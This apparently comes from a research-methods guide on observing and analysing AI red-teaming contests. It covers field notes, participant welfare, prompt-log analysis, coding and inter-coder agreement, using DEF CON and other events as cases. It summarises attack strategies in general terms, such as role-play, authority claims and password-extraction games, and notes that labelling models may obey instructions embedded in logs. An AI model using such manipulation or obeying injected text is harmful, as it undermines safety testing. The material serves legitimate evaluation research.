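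The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers information that identifies someone even indirectly, so information with codes in place of names is still covered for whoever holds the key. The regulation sets stricter conditions for information about health, religion or sexual orientation, which people may well reveal when they test a model for bias. Researchers can reduce the risk of participants being identified by keeping the list of seats and times in a separate encrypted file, writing "on the first afternoon" instead of 14:20, and paraphrasing prompts whose wording doesn't matter. Before publication, a colleague can try to identify a participant using only the draft and what the organisers have made public.

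### Storing notes that contain harmful outputs

An observer at a red-teaming event may see instructions for following someone, abuse aimed at an ethnic group, or a stranger's personal details. Copying this material into a notebook puts it outside the organisers' security. The notes usually need only the conversation's identifier and a general description, such as "story gives a way to obtain a woman's schedule", and the exact text can stay in the log. If the wording matters, it can go in a restricted file with a deletion date and a label warning colleagues about its content.

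Observers need the organisers' approval before putting any notes into an online transcription service or AI assistant, because uploading notes that describe an unfixed fault discloses it to another company. Possessing sexual images of children is illegal in most countries, so an observer should never photograph or copy them, and should know before the event whom to call if any appear.

### A Korean study of the cost to participants

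People can only consent properly if they know how the task might affect them, and there is little systematic research on this. The Korean study on stereotypes about regional universities provides some of the few measurements of these effects. The researchers advertised on two online forums, with a warning about offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. They excluded seven applicants based on a trauma questionnaire and gave them information about counselling. The final 20 participants each received $38 for a video session of two hours or more.

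Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice produce stereotypes about their own group, and judged whether they had succeeded. The table shows how their scores on psychological scales changed. Cohen's d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

| Scale | Change after the task | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
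| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.09 | 0.708 |

The fall in group esteem is the weakest of the four significant results. With six outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, which only the other three meet. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers can't separate the effect of reading insults about one's own group from the effect of reading any harmful text, or of working hard for 45 minutes. They also didn't follow participants over time, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

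The interviews suggest that participants could be hurt whether their attacks succeeded or failed. Participants rated 52 of 82 attacks (63%) as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. One said she had succeeded so well that it made her angry. Another said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". A participant whose attacks all failed described the shame of trying to get a chatbot to agree that he was inferior. In a prompt log, his session would look like a good result because the model had resisted every attack.

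The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because of reactions such as a pounding heart and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Nobody later reported sustained distress. Fourteen participants said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Organisers therefore can't assume that a participant who wants to continue is unharmed.

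The researchers paid people in full even if they stopped early, limited them to one 45-minute block, and had staff with counselling training watch for distress. They recommend teaching participants beforehand how models come to produce stereotypes, counting safe responses as achievements too, and offering care after the session. They didn't test which of these measures helps, and they admit their own safeguards were feasible mainly because the study was small.

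The organisers of a contest with more than 2,000 participants can't screen everyone for trauma, but they can state on the task sheet what kind of content each task tends to produce, let people switch tasks without losing points, and give some credit for a well-documented refusal. If only successes earn points, people have a reason to continue with a task that upsets them.

Observers should also agree before the event on when to stop writing and fetch a facilitator. The Korean participants discussed their feelings in a private interview with a debriefing, but an observer who asks how it felt while the next person waits for the seat can offer neither privacy nor a debriefing. Observers are exposed to the outputs too. Each member of an eight-person team at DEF CON 31 would have read over people's shoulders for about 12 hours, 16 times as long as a Korean participant spent on the task, although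 much of what they read would have been refusals and platitudes.

### Taylor's fieldwork in the Philippines

For professional red-teamers, exposure can last for months. In *Red Teaming and the Operationalising of Responsibility*, the sociologist Alex Taylor announced fieldwork on outsourced red-teaming at "data enrichment" centres in the Philippines. He planned to question the industry's portrayal of red-teaming as a fix for toxic outputs, and to study how technology companies turn responsibility into routine operations that workers elsewhere carry out.

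Taylor later helped organise a workshop on red-teamers' expertise and well-being at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for scenario libraries and for methods that align automated testing with human expertise, but doesn't report on the centres in the Philippines.

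To get access to such a centre, a researcher probably needs agreement from the developer that buys the work, the contractor that runs the centre and each worker they observe. The workers are least able to refuse, because the contractor that admits the researcher also employs them. The researcher can make refusal safer by interviewing workers away from the centre and never telling the contractor which workers agreed to take part.

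## Watching a session and writing field notes

An observer starts by reading the written rules before the session. These show what the organisers intended, before facilitators explain, shorten or forget any of it.

### Collecting the written rules

The observer should keep a copy of everything participants can read: the task sheet, the scoring rules, the terms of use, the signs on the walls and the text on the testing platform's opening screen. Organisers can change the platform's text at any time, so it is worth taking a screenshot at the start of each day and again after lunch.

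Tasks can change shortly before an event. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser of the DEF CON 31 contest describes an earlier trial with students at South by Southwest. He and a colleague wrote several of the tasks the night before because they didn't have enough, and a software bug then prevented any grading. An observer who had collected the tasks a week earlier would have missed some of them.

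### Recording the briefing

Next, someone explains the rules aloud. If the organisers and the speaker agree, an audio recording is the best record. Otherwise, one observer's only job during the briefing should be to write down the speaker's examples, any definition of harm, the warnings, the jokes, and the audience's questions with the answers given. The exact words matter more here than at almost any other point in the day. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with no human participants.

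In their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues found that the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed differed along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text of the instructions: how narrowly it specifies a subject area, how long it is, whether it includes examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the expertise required, the system and interface under attack, the rules of conduct, each person's role, the method for judging results, the reporting format, the limits on time or attempts, whether people work simultaneously, and the incentives. For example, Anthropic told its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

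The researchers then tested whether such differences affect results. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human participants, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to ask for each of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at each of three levels of detail, which gave 45 instruction sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise one added instructions for making the poison ricin.

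One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, and an automated procedure refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 simulated attacks. Another model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and 6 or more counted as a success. The table shows the success rates among the 20,812 attacks that produced a usable response.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
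| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named at the middle level | 16.1% |
| Harm named precisely | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With explicit definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without explicit definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when the instructions defined harm. Medium-length instructions worked less well than short or long ones. For physical harm and autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more precise, but for psychological harm the most precise version had the highest success rate, 22.7%. Against the largest target model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when they started from the broad version of physical harm, compared with 5.3% when they started from the most precise version. The researchers think that naming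 something as dangerous as ricin triggers the model's safeguards.

The evidence is stronger for some of these results than for others. The researchers assigned the harm and the level of detail themselves, so they can say with some confidence that these properties caused differences in success. But examples and definitions came with the original templates, and judging by the averages, only about two of the five templates had examples. Any other feature particular to those templates could have caused the difference. The effect of definitions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and all four properties together explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes. The main patterns did hold when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

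The attackers were also models, and Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace research with human participants. The effect of examples seems most likely to carry over to people, who also copy what they have just seen work. The effect of definitions is harder to predict. The researchers suggest that a formal definition may trigger refusals, but a person could use the same definition to recognise a fault they would otherwise have missed.

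A facilitator can change the instructions in one sentence by giving an example that isn't on the task sheet. Suppose the ten o'clock briefing includes a demonstration of a successful attack and the eleven o'clock briefing doesn't. The two groups have had different instructions, although the organisers will publish the same task sheet for both. The researchers acknowledge that published reports may leave out such spoken clarifications, so nobody knows how often this happens.

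An observer should attend several briefings on the same day, because a speaker who has given the talk six times will probably have shortened it. The thirteen dimensions make a good checklist, but it's better to go through them after the talk, because an observer who is filling in boxes may miss details such as a joke that makes half the room think the task is easy.

### Mapping the room

The map is easiest to draw while the room is empty. It should show the seat numbers, the entrance and the queue, the scoreboard if there is one, where the facilitators stand, and which screens a person at each seat can read without leaning. Once people sit down, the observer marks who arrived together. The observer should also write the date and time on the map, and draw a new one whenever somebody moves the furniture.

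Observers should record their first impressions beside the map. *Writing Ethnographic Fieldnotes* (Emerson, Fretz and Shaw, 2011), a standard guide, advises noting the noise, the equipment, the number of people and how they dress and move, because observers soon stop noticing such things. A security professional who has been to a dozen contests may already have stopped. For observers who already know a setting, the guide recommends watching how newcomers learn and react.

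The observer should also record the time on their watch and the time on the contest platform in the same entry, because a two-minute difference will make it harder to match the notes with the log.

Field notes should also record exactly when equipment fails. On the Friday morning of the DEF CON 31 contest, faulty logins used up people's registration codes before the system created their accounts. At noon, according to AI Village, the network went down for about 30 minutes. Anyone whose 50-minute turn began then would have lost more than half of it, and in the log they could look much like someone who typed little because they had run out of ideas.

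### Watching the tables

Observers go to the seats assigned by the sampling plan and ask permission before reading anyone's screen. Emerson and colleagues advise them to describe how people do things before asking why. They borrow an example from the sociologist Jack Katz about buying petrol. The obvious reason is "Because I was low on gas", but describing the purchase closely reveals details that this doesn't explain, such as how far the driver filled the tank, which pump he chose and why he paid by card instead of cash.

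At a contest, "she gave up because the task was too hard" is an explanation. An observer describing the same moment might write that she read the third refusal twice, looked at the scoreboard, asked her neighbour how many points he had and then opened an easier task. She may have found the task too hard, or she may have worked out that she could earn more points elsewhere in the time left.

The table lists the things most worth recording because the log holds little or no trace of them.

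| What happens | What to write down | What the log might show |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator gives a hint | The exact words, and who was close enough to hear | A sudden change of tactic |
| Neighbours talk | Who spoke first, and what each of them did next | Similar prompts from two accounts |
| Someone abandons an attempt | The last thing they did or said before stopping | A conversation that ends |
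| Someone makes a joke | What people laughed at, and who didn't laugh | A prompt that looks serious |
| People wait | When the wait began and ended, and any announced cause | A gap, or nothing at all |
| People argue over what counts as harm | Each side's words, and the rule or example they cite | A submission, or none |
| Someone leaves early | The time, their current task and any parting remark | A session that stops short |

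Observers can easily neglect abandoned attempts because nothing seems to be happening. AI Village reports that all conversations in the 2023 contest averaged 10.29 turns, while accepted submissions averaged 8.68. The organisers' slides give 9.4 messages per conversation, so the two sources must have counted differently. The organiser suggests limiting the number of turns in easier tasks so that people try more approaches. Whether this would help depends on what people were doing in the long conversations. Some may have been close to a result, while others may not have realised that they could start again. An observer can find out by staying with a few of these people to the end.

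Observers also have to write down things they don't yet understand. Emerson and colleagues describe a student who, on her first visit to a residential programme for former prostitutes, heard a resident tell the director that a woman named Julie had cut her hair. The director replied that if Julie was happy, she was happy too, but a few minutes later she telephoned a colleague about it in a serious voice. Julie had once left the programme and gone back to prostitution. The staff had readmitted her on condition that she stop concentrating on her appearance, so they took the haircut as a warning sign. The student could easily have left the first remark out of her notes. A similar remark at a contest might be a facilitator saying only "oh, that one" on hearing which model a participant is attacking.

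People will notice the observer writing. At a red-teaming event, a paper notebook is better than a phone. The open textbook chapter *Ethnography* recommends a phone because an ethnographer typing on one looks like anybody else sending a message, but participants should know who is observing them. A phone held near a screen also looks like an attempt to photograph someone's method. Abbreviations make the notebook harder for a passer-by to read.

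The observer also needs answers ready for the obvious questions. Emerson and colleagues describe a mediator in a divorce study who asked the researcher how she decided what to write down. They also describe a cashier who asked a student observing a campus bookshop whether she was a spy for a rival shop. The student replied that she was only spying for sociology, which made things worse. At an AI contest, participants may suspect that the observer works for one of the developers, so saying plainly who pays for the study is safer than joking.

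If a participant asks the observer for help, the observer records both the request and the answer. *Fieldnotes in Ethnographic Research*, the first chapter of Emerson, Fretz and Shaw's guide, argues that an observer always affects the setting and can learn from how people respond. For instance, participants who keep asking the observer what counts as harm probably haven't had a clear answer from anyone else. But if a participant types what the observer suggested, researchers should analyze that prompt separately.

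### Following disputes to the graders

When participants argue about whether an output is harmful, the observer should note the seat and time, then find out what the grader decides. In July 2023 the DEF CON organisers tested their grading at Howard University. According to AI Village, the models produced about 10,000 responses in an hour and participants sent in a few hundred submissions. With roughly one grader for every five people, the organisers were able to keep up. They concluded that one person could do the first sorting but that final grades needed more than one. The organiser who wrote the account couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background.

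At the same ratio, a room with 156 terminals would need about 31 graders, far too many for a small team to watch. The team can more practically follow particular disputes from the table to the grade. For each one, the observer records what the grader says on first reading, which rule they cite, whom they consult and how long the decision takes. If a grader passes a submission to a colleague because it is in Tamil or depends on understanding a regional insult, the observer records that too, since the final record may contain only the colleague's decision.

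When a program does the grading, the observer can sit with whoever wrote its scoring instructions or checks its borderline cases. Grading often continues after the hall closes, so the observer should ask in advance where it will happen.

### Staying for the prizes

The closing session is worth staying for, although many participants have left by then, because the observer can hear which attacks the organisers praise, which get applause, and what totals they announce. The observer should copy the totals exactly and ask the organisers what they counted, because the published figures may differ and people will remember this better that afternoon than a year later.

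Winners usually explain how they won. The observer should record these explanations as the winners' accounts rather than as fact, because someone who tried forty things will tend to describe the one that worked and make it sound planned. The observer should also note who is still in the room, since the people who stay are likely to have done well or to know the organisers.

The organisers' review after the event is useful to observe, if they allow it. AI Village reports that after the 2023 contest, people commented on how the queue worked and suggested online demonstrations for those waiting.

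### From jotting to full note to memo

Emerson and colleagues describe three kinds of writing that suit different moments. A jotting is a few words the observer writes on the spot as a reminder. A full field note is a detailed account the observer writes from the jottings after leaving the scene, preferably the same day. An analytic memo is a longer piece in which the observer starts to work out what the notes might mean.

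For jottings, they recommend recording people's actual words and concrete details, especially ones the observer would easily forget. "Angry" is a poor jotting because by evening it will bring back only a vague impression. A note of what the person said and did with their hands is more useful. They also warn against guessing at motives, since an observer who sees an outburst can't tell whether it came from insecurity, tiredness or a quarrel that began the week before.

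The following scene is invented. A participant is trying to get unsafe medical advice from a model. Honey can give babies under a year old botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning, but she doesn't know this. The observer jots:

> At 14:20, s41 at T6 is working on the unsafe medical advice task. s41 asks about a cough in a 10-month-old baby, and the model suggests honey. s41 says "Boring" and opens a new chat. At 14:24, s42 says, "you can't give a baby honey". s41 replies, "that's not harm, that's my gran", and both laugh. At 14:26, F2 stops and asks what's funny, then says, "If a doctor would wince, send it in." s43 looks up. s41 goes back to the old chat and submits it at 14:27.

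T, s and F stand for table, seat and facilitator. That evening, the observer writes the full note:

> At 14:20, the observer was behind seat 42 at table 6 and could clearly see the screen at seat 41. The woman at seat 41 had chosen the task on unsafe medical advice. She told the model that her ten-month-old had a cough and asked what to give him. The model recommended a spoonful of honey. She said "boring" and opened a new conversation. At 14:24, the man at seat 42, who had been reading her screen, told her, "You can't give a baby honey." She answered, "That's not harm, that's my gran." They both laughed. At 14:26, a facilitator in a blue shirt (F2) stopped and asked what was funny. The man explained. F2 said, "If a doctor would wince, send it in." The man at seat 43 looked up from his keyboard. The woman went back to her first conversation and submitted it at 14:27. Comment: The task sheet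 asks for advice that "could cause serious injury". F2's test sounds easier to pass. It is unclear whether the man at seat 43 heard it.

The note separates description, quotation and interpretation. Description has no mark. Quotation marks enclose only words that the observer wrote down while someone was speaking them. F2's question appears without quotation marks because the jotting has only its gist, in brackets. Emerson and colleagues show the same use of brackets in a student's jottings from a court hearing, where the student missed the end of a judge's sentence while writing down the beginning. Interpretation appears only after the word "Comment", so a reader who disagrees with it can skip it without losing any of the events.

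The memo comes last:

> My question on Saturday night is what facilitators say counts as harm. The woman at seat 41 had a dangerous answer at 14:20 and didn't recognise it. Before she submitted it, her neighbour told her about honey and F2 gave her a test that isn't on the task sheet. Either might have been enough to make her submit it. If F2 uses the same test at other tables, those tables may submit more for reasons unrelated to the model. But this is one case, and she might have gone back to the answer anyway. Tomorrow I will follow F2 for one turn, ask two other facilitators how they answer "does this count?", and find out whether the graders would use the doctor test.

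The memo is useful mostly because its last paragraph gives the team something to do on Sunday. For a long study, Emerson and colleagues recommend brief comments starting on the first day, a one-paragraph commentary at the end of each set of notes, and longer memos within weeks. A contest will be over by then, so the first memo has to come right after the first day's notes.

Two careful observers at table 6 would still have written different notes. *Fieldnotes in Ethnographic Research* compares students' descriptions of express checkout lines in Los Angeles supermarkets. One student concentrated on the cashier and on how close the customers stood to one another. Another wrote mostly about trying to be polite with the bar that separates customers' groceries. Both accounts could be accurate. A team therefore shouldn't merge two observers' notes into one agreed version, and each note should say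 where the observer stood and what they couldn't see.

Writing field notes takes time away from watching. One solution is to watch one 50-minute turn and write during the next. The observer sees half as many sessions but has a good chance of remembering them.

### When the event is online

At an online event, people work together through chat channels, video calls and shared documents instead of in a room. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) planned a one-day workshop for 20 to 30 people, some in person and others by video. In a 45-minute exercise, an organiser would sit with each group and introduce Gandalf, a practice system that players try to trick into revealing a password. The group would then try to get harmful behaviour from a popular model and write a one-page report on its findings.

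Participants would talk on a Discord server before, during and after the workshop. During the workshop, they would also have the Zoom chat, shared Google documents, an online whiteboard, and breakout rooms that paired remote participants with people on site. A remark that someone in a hall would make to a neighbour could appear in any of these places. An observer needs access to all of them beforehand and has to choose which breakout room to watch, as they would choose a table in a hall. The observer can't see private messages unless participants offer to share them.

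Chat records exact words and times without any note-taking, but people can edit or delete messages. The observer should export the channels, with permission, as soon as the event ends and preferably once during it. The version history of a shared document may also show what a group wrote and then removed from its report. Participants may be in several countries, so all notes should use the same time zone.

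A screen recording can show some things better than an observer in a hall could see them, such as a search in another window or a prompt that the participant typed and then deleted, which never reaches the log. It doesn't capture a second device, a conversation with a flatmate or the participant's face if the camera is off. When nothing moves on the screen for four minutes, the participant may be thinking or may have left the desk. The researcher can often find out by sending a short message afterwards, asking, for example, what happened at 15:10.

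Twenty people recording a 45-minute exercise produce 15 hours of video, so the team should decide beforehand which parts to watch in full. Participants need to give separate consent to recording and should close their email before recording starts.

Some online contests last for weeks, too long for anyone to watch continuously, so the observer might choose the opening day, the last hours before the deadline and the day after a large change on the scoreboard. Participants also more easily forget an observer who is only a name in a list. It helps to add "researcher, observing" to the display name and post a reminder in the chat at the start of each session.

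### How bad notes give themselves away

Observers drift towards lively tables, which skews their notes. The same few seat numbers recur, laughter appears on every page, and most of the recorded attacks succeed. Few entries describe a person reading refusals alone for ten minutes, although such people may make up much of the room. If observers compare the seat numbers in their notes with the sampling plan at lunchtime, they can spot the problem while there is still time to correct it.

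Notes written days after a session tend to be too tidy. The times are round numbers, there are few direct quotations, and everyone speaks in the observer's style. Events follow one another for clear reasons, because the observer now knows how the session ended and has forgotten the detours. A late account of the scene at table 6 might describe a facilitator helping a participant recognise a dangerous answer, but omit the neighbour who spotted it first. If a delay is unavoidable, the observer should record the dates of both the event and the writing, and keep the original jottings.

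The third common failure is to record conclusions instead of events. Emerson and colleagues give the example of an observer at a probation interview who jotted that the young person was "very compliant—always agrees". At a contest, the equivalents are "participants were engaged", "the facilitator was helpful" and "there was some confusion about the rules". Such sentences give no clock times and describe almost no actions. A colleague who wasn't there can test a page of notes by trying to say what the person in one named seat did between two times. If the colleague can report only what the observer thought of that person, the observer should rewrite the page from the jottings that night.

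## Analysing the prompts and outputs

Eight observers in a hall of 156 terminals see about 5% of what happens on the screens. The prompt log covers nearly all of it, so it is the better source for measuring how often something happened. But someone has to decide what to count and what each conversation contains, and different decisions can produce very different results from the same log.

### What the log holds and leaves out

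A prompt log is usually a set of linked tables. One lists the accounts, and another lists the conversations, each with its account, task, model code name and starting time. Others hold the messages in order and the submissions with the graders' decisions. Before analysis, it is worth checking that every submission links to exactly one conversation and that no recorded times fall outside opening hours.

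At the 2024 DEF CON contest, one program ran the model and collected the reports, and another handled messages between participants and the adjudicators, who graded the reports. According to *To Err is AI*, the organisers logged every prompt and output, which stopped participants from presenting only the failures. But the adjudicators also explained a great deal in person, at what amounted to a help desk, and the software couldn't record these explanations.

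A log of prompts and outputs may also omit the settings of the system under test. In 2024 the language model, OLMo, worked with a separate safety filter, WildGuard. While processing reports, the adjudicators discovered that the event's set-up was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. Someone reading only the conversations could easily have blamed OLMo for faults that came partly from this arrangement. The researcher should ask for a dated copy of the settings along with the log.

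Gaps between prompts are also ambiguous. In *DEF CON 31 AIV Post Mortem* (2024), a maintainer of the testing platform reports that, besides the half-hour network failure, the first day of the 2023 contest had slow responses from 12:00 to 14:30. If a log stores the time of each prompt but not of each reply, a participant who waited two minutes for an answer looks the same as one who spent two minutes thinking.

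Logs can also contain data that nobody meant to collect. While fixing the faulty logins that morning, the platform's engineers put users' email addresses and passwords into URLs, which the security logs then stored. AI Village says its team promptly deleted the passwords from its own logs, and that Scale AI assured the team it had done the same. Researchers should check a log for such data before copying it.

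### Choosing what to count

A success rate calculated from a log can use at least four different denominators: messages, conversations, submissions or people. The table uses the 2,702 submissions that graders accepted at the 2023 contest. The number of messages comes from the organisers' press release on Business Wire, and the other counts come from their slides.

| Unit | Number | Accepted submissions per unit |
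|---|---|---|
| Message | More than 165,000 | 1.6% |
| Conversation | 17,469 | 15.5% |
| Submission | 6,384 | 42.3% |
| Listed user | 2,244 | 1.2 per user |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The rate per submission mostly measures how well participants predicted what graders would accept. The rate per conversation comes closer to measuring how often an attempt worked, although a participant may open several conversations for one idea or try several ideas in one conversation. The last row is an average, not a rate. An analyst needs the individual records to find the share of people who had at least one success, because a few people may account for many of the accepted submissions.

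These units are easy to confuse. The graders accepted 2,702 submissions, but ITPro Today described the organisers as sifting through "2,702 submissions from 2,244 contestants". Participants submitted 36.5% of their conversations, but a reader who divided 2,702 by the number of conversations would put the share at 15.5%.

Success rates per person and per attempt can differ widely, as they did in the 2026 contest in Singapore. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), every participant solved at least one challenge in each language, a success rate of 100% per person. Only six people, fewer than 8%, solved all seven in both languages. The success rate per attempt in English ranged from 21.59% to 48.15%, depending on the type of strategy.

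For the regional languages, IMDA gives an average across all the countries. If that means averaging the countries' rates, a country with few attempts counts as much as one with many. For example, if one country's team succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and another's in 9 of 90, the average of their rates would be 50%, even though only 18% of all their attempts succeeded.

Contest rules can affect which attempts players submit, and therefore the success rate. In GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile industry's trade association, the success rate is successful submissions divided by all submissions, and it breaks ties between players. A careful player will therefore hold back doubtful cases, which raises the published rate without any change in the model.

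The conversation is the best starting point for most studies because it keeps each output with the messages that led to it. Analysts can then add columns for the submission and the person. When they publish a rate, they should give both the numerator and the denominator, as in "2,702 of 6,384 submissions", so that readers can calculate other rates.

### Writing a codebook

Conversations need labels before they can be counted, and the coders who assign them need written rules. A codebook lists the labels with a definition and examples of each. The codebook below has four parts and describes strategies only in general terms, so the team can publish it without giving instructions for carrying them out.

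| What to label | Possible labels | Rule for difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's apparent aim | Complete the task; explore; joke or demonstrate; can't tell | Use the chosen task and the earlier messages, never the outcome |
| Strategy | Plain question; role or story; claim of authority; change of language; series of small steps; other | Label every strategy in the conversation and mark the last one before the fault |
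| Fault in the output | None; false statement; harmful content; disclosure of protected information; refusal of a legitimate request; can't tell | Decide before looking at the grade |
| Grader's decision | Not submitted; accepted; rejected; pending | Copy it from the log with its date and any reason |

Coders can only infer an aim, hence the word "apparent". For example, if they know that Claire chose the surveillance task in 2023, they can reasonably label her aim as completing that task.

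Coders should judge the output separately from the grade because a rejected submission may still contain a harmful output. In 2024 the adjudicators sent back most reports at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. They most often rejected a report because it showed one example of a known problem instead of a systematic flaw. If coders had treated "rejected" as "no fault", they would have concluded that the model resisted attacks that had succeeded.

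A refusal can also be a fault. In the pilot of its programme for testing AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined an application as violating its guardrails if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content.

To draft the codebook, two people might read about 50 conversations, including abandoned ones and rejected submissions. Each then labels another 50 independently. For every disagreement, they write down the rule that would have settled it and add it to the codebook, with the conversation as an example. The next round of labelling needs new conversations, because the coders will remember what they agreed about the old ones.

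When the trials stop producing new rules, the team freezes a dated version of the codebook and starts the main coding. Two people should independently label at least part of the material, say a random fifth, and one person can label the rest. If a rule changes halfway through, someone has to recheck the earlier conversations. It also helps to have coders relabel a few old conversations near the end, because they may stop noticing mild insults after reading 300 of them.

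Few teams can label a whole log by hand. At three minutes each, the 17,469 conversations of 2023 would take one person about 870 hours. A random sample of 400 would take 20 hours and give percentages accurate to within about five points either way. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because conversations from the same table tend to be similar. About 62 of the 400 would be accepted submissions. That is probably too few to compare strategies among successes, so a team that wants to make that comparison should draw a second sample from the accepted submissions alone.

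### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if there are only two labels. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the outputs from 100 invented prompts and answer one question about each: does it contain a harmful stereotype?

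| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 40 + 35 = 75 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each coder had kept their own totals of yes and no labels but assigned them at random. Both would say yes with probability 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275, and both would say no with probability 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. This means the coders achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

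On one widely used scale, a kappa of 0.50 is "moderate", but the cut-offs are only conventions. The effect of the coders' disagreement on the success rate is easier to interpret. The first coder would report that 55% of outputs were harmful, and the second 50%. The rate is 40% if both coders must judge an output harmful for it to count, and 65% if one is enough.

Kappa can also look poor when a fault is rare. Suppose two coders agree that 94 of 100 outputs are harmless and 2 are harmful, and each finds 2 more harmful outputs that the other considers harmless. They agree on 96% of the outputs, but kappa is only 0.48 because chance agreement is about 92%. A team should therefore publish the whole table for each label, since kappas as close as 0.50 and 0.48 can describe very different situations.

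### When coders disagree about harm

When kappa is low, researchers usually tighten the definitions and train the coders again. This works if the codebook was vague or somebody misread it, but not if both coders understand the definition and still disagree about whether an output is harmful.

The 2024 adjudicators encountered this problem. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, and sometimes on the culture, since some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one country and celebrated in another. A stricter definition would make the coders more consistent in such cases, but only by adopting one side's view.

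Coders can find out which kind of disagreement they have by writing one sentence of reasoning for each label and then reading each other's sentences. If one says "I missed that", the problem was attention or knowledge. If each can state the other's reason fairly and neither changes their mind, the disagreement is a finding, and the team should keep both labels. In the example above, it would matter a great deal if most of the 15 outputs that only the first coder considered harmful were about the region she comes from.

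*STAR* (2024), a method for red-teaming language models, matches annotators (coders) to the material by expertise and demographic group, and adds an arbitration step that takes account of their reasoning. GSMA's contest requires two of three judges to approve a submission. A majority vote is sensible for awarding prizes, but the log should preserve all three votes, because a 2–1 decision about an ethnic joke may be more informative than a unanimous one.

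Coders can also agree closely and still be wrong. Two coders who know as little about infant botulism as the invented participant at table 6 would both label the advice about honey harmless, which would raise their kappa.

### Letting a language model do the coding

A language model can label thousands of conversations overnight, compared with an estimated 870 hours by hand. It is most useful for labels that require little judgement, such as which language a prompt is in or whether a reply is a refusal. For a few labels, such as the number of messages, an ordinary script is cheaper to run and more reliable.

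Models are less trustworthy at judging harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that automated toxicity scores obscure the cultural context in which people recognise harm. *To Err is AI* reports that the automated scoring tools at the 2024 contest "proved more confusing than useful". The organisers said the most powerful single addition they could make was a way for participants to label outputs by hand. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University that attended the contest, found that automation made it easier to run the same prompt many times but couldn't determine what counted as a failure.

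Even a fairly accurate model can badly distort a success rate when faults are rare. Suppose 5% of conversations contain a fault, and the model detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 48. The team would report a rate of 9.3%, nearly twice the true figure, and more than half of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

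Red-teaming logs pose a further difficulty because they are full of text that people wrote to manipulate language models. A model labelling these conversations may follow an instruction inside one of them. If the labelling model comes from the same developer as the model under test, it may also share that model's blind spots.

A reasonable compromise is to have people double-code a random sample first, then measure the model's agreement with them separately for each label and each language, because a good overall kappa can hide poor agreement in Khmer if most of the sample is in English. People can then check everything the model flags, and a random selection of what it passed to find faults it missed.

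### What organisers found in the DEF CON 31 log

The organisers of the 2023 contest put the data on GitHub and published a report. They called the data the largest "semi-public" collection of conversations with several models. The organisers' summary, reprinted by OODA Loop, groups the tasks into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. It reports that asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked, and that users who sounded authoritative could get the model to agree with false claims.

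According to ITPro Today, graders accepted 76% of submissions on faulty maths, 61% on geographic misinformation and 45% on legal misinformation. These are rates per submission, so they don't show that the models were worse at arithmetic than at law. Even if the models were equally unreliable on both subjects, the rates could differ because a participant can check a sum in seconds and submit only real mistakes, whereas few people in the hall could check a claim about the law.

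Conversation length is also hard to interpret. In 15 of 20 challenges, accepted conversations were shorter than rejected ones, and AI Village notes that the five exceptions were more subjective. It may take longer to show that a model is biased than to get a wrong sum from it, or graders may have found long conversations more persuasive when there was no clear right answer. Coders could investigate this by marking the message where the fault first appears.

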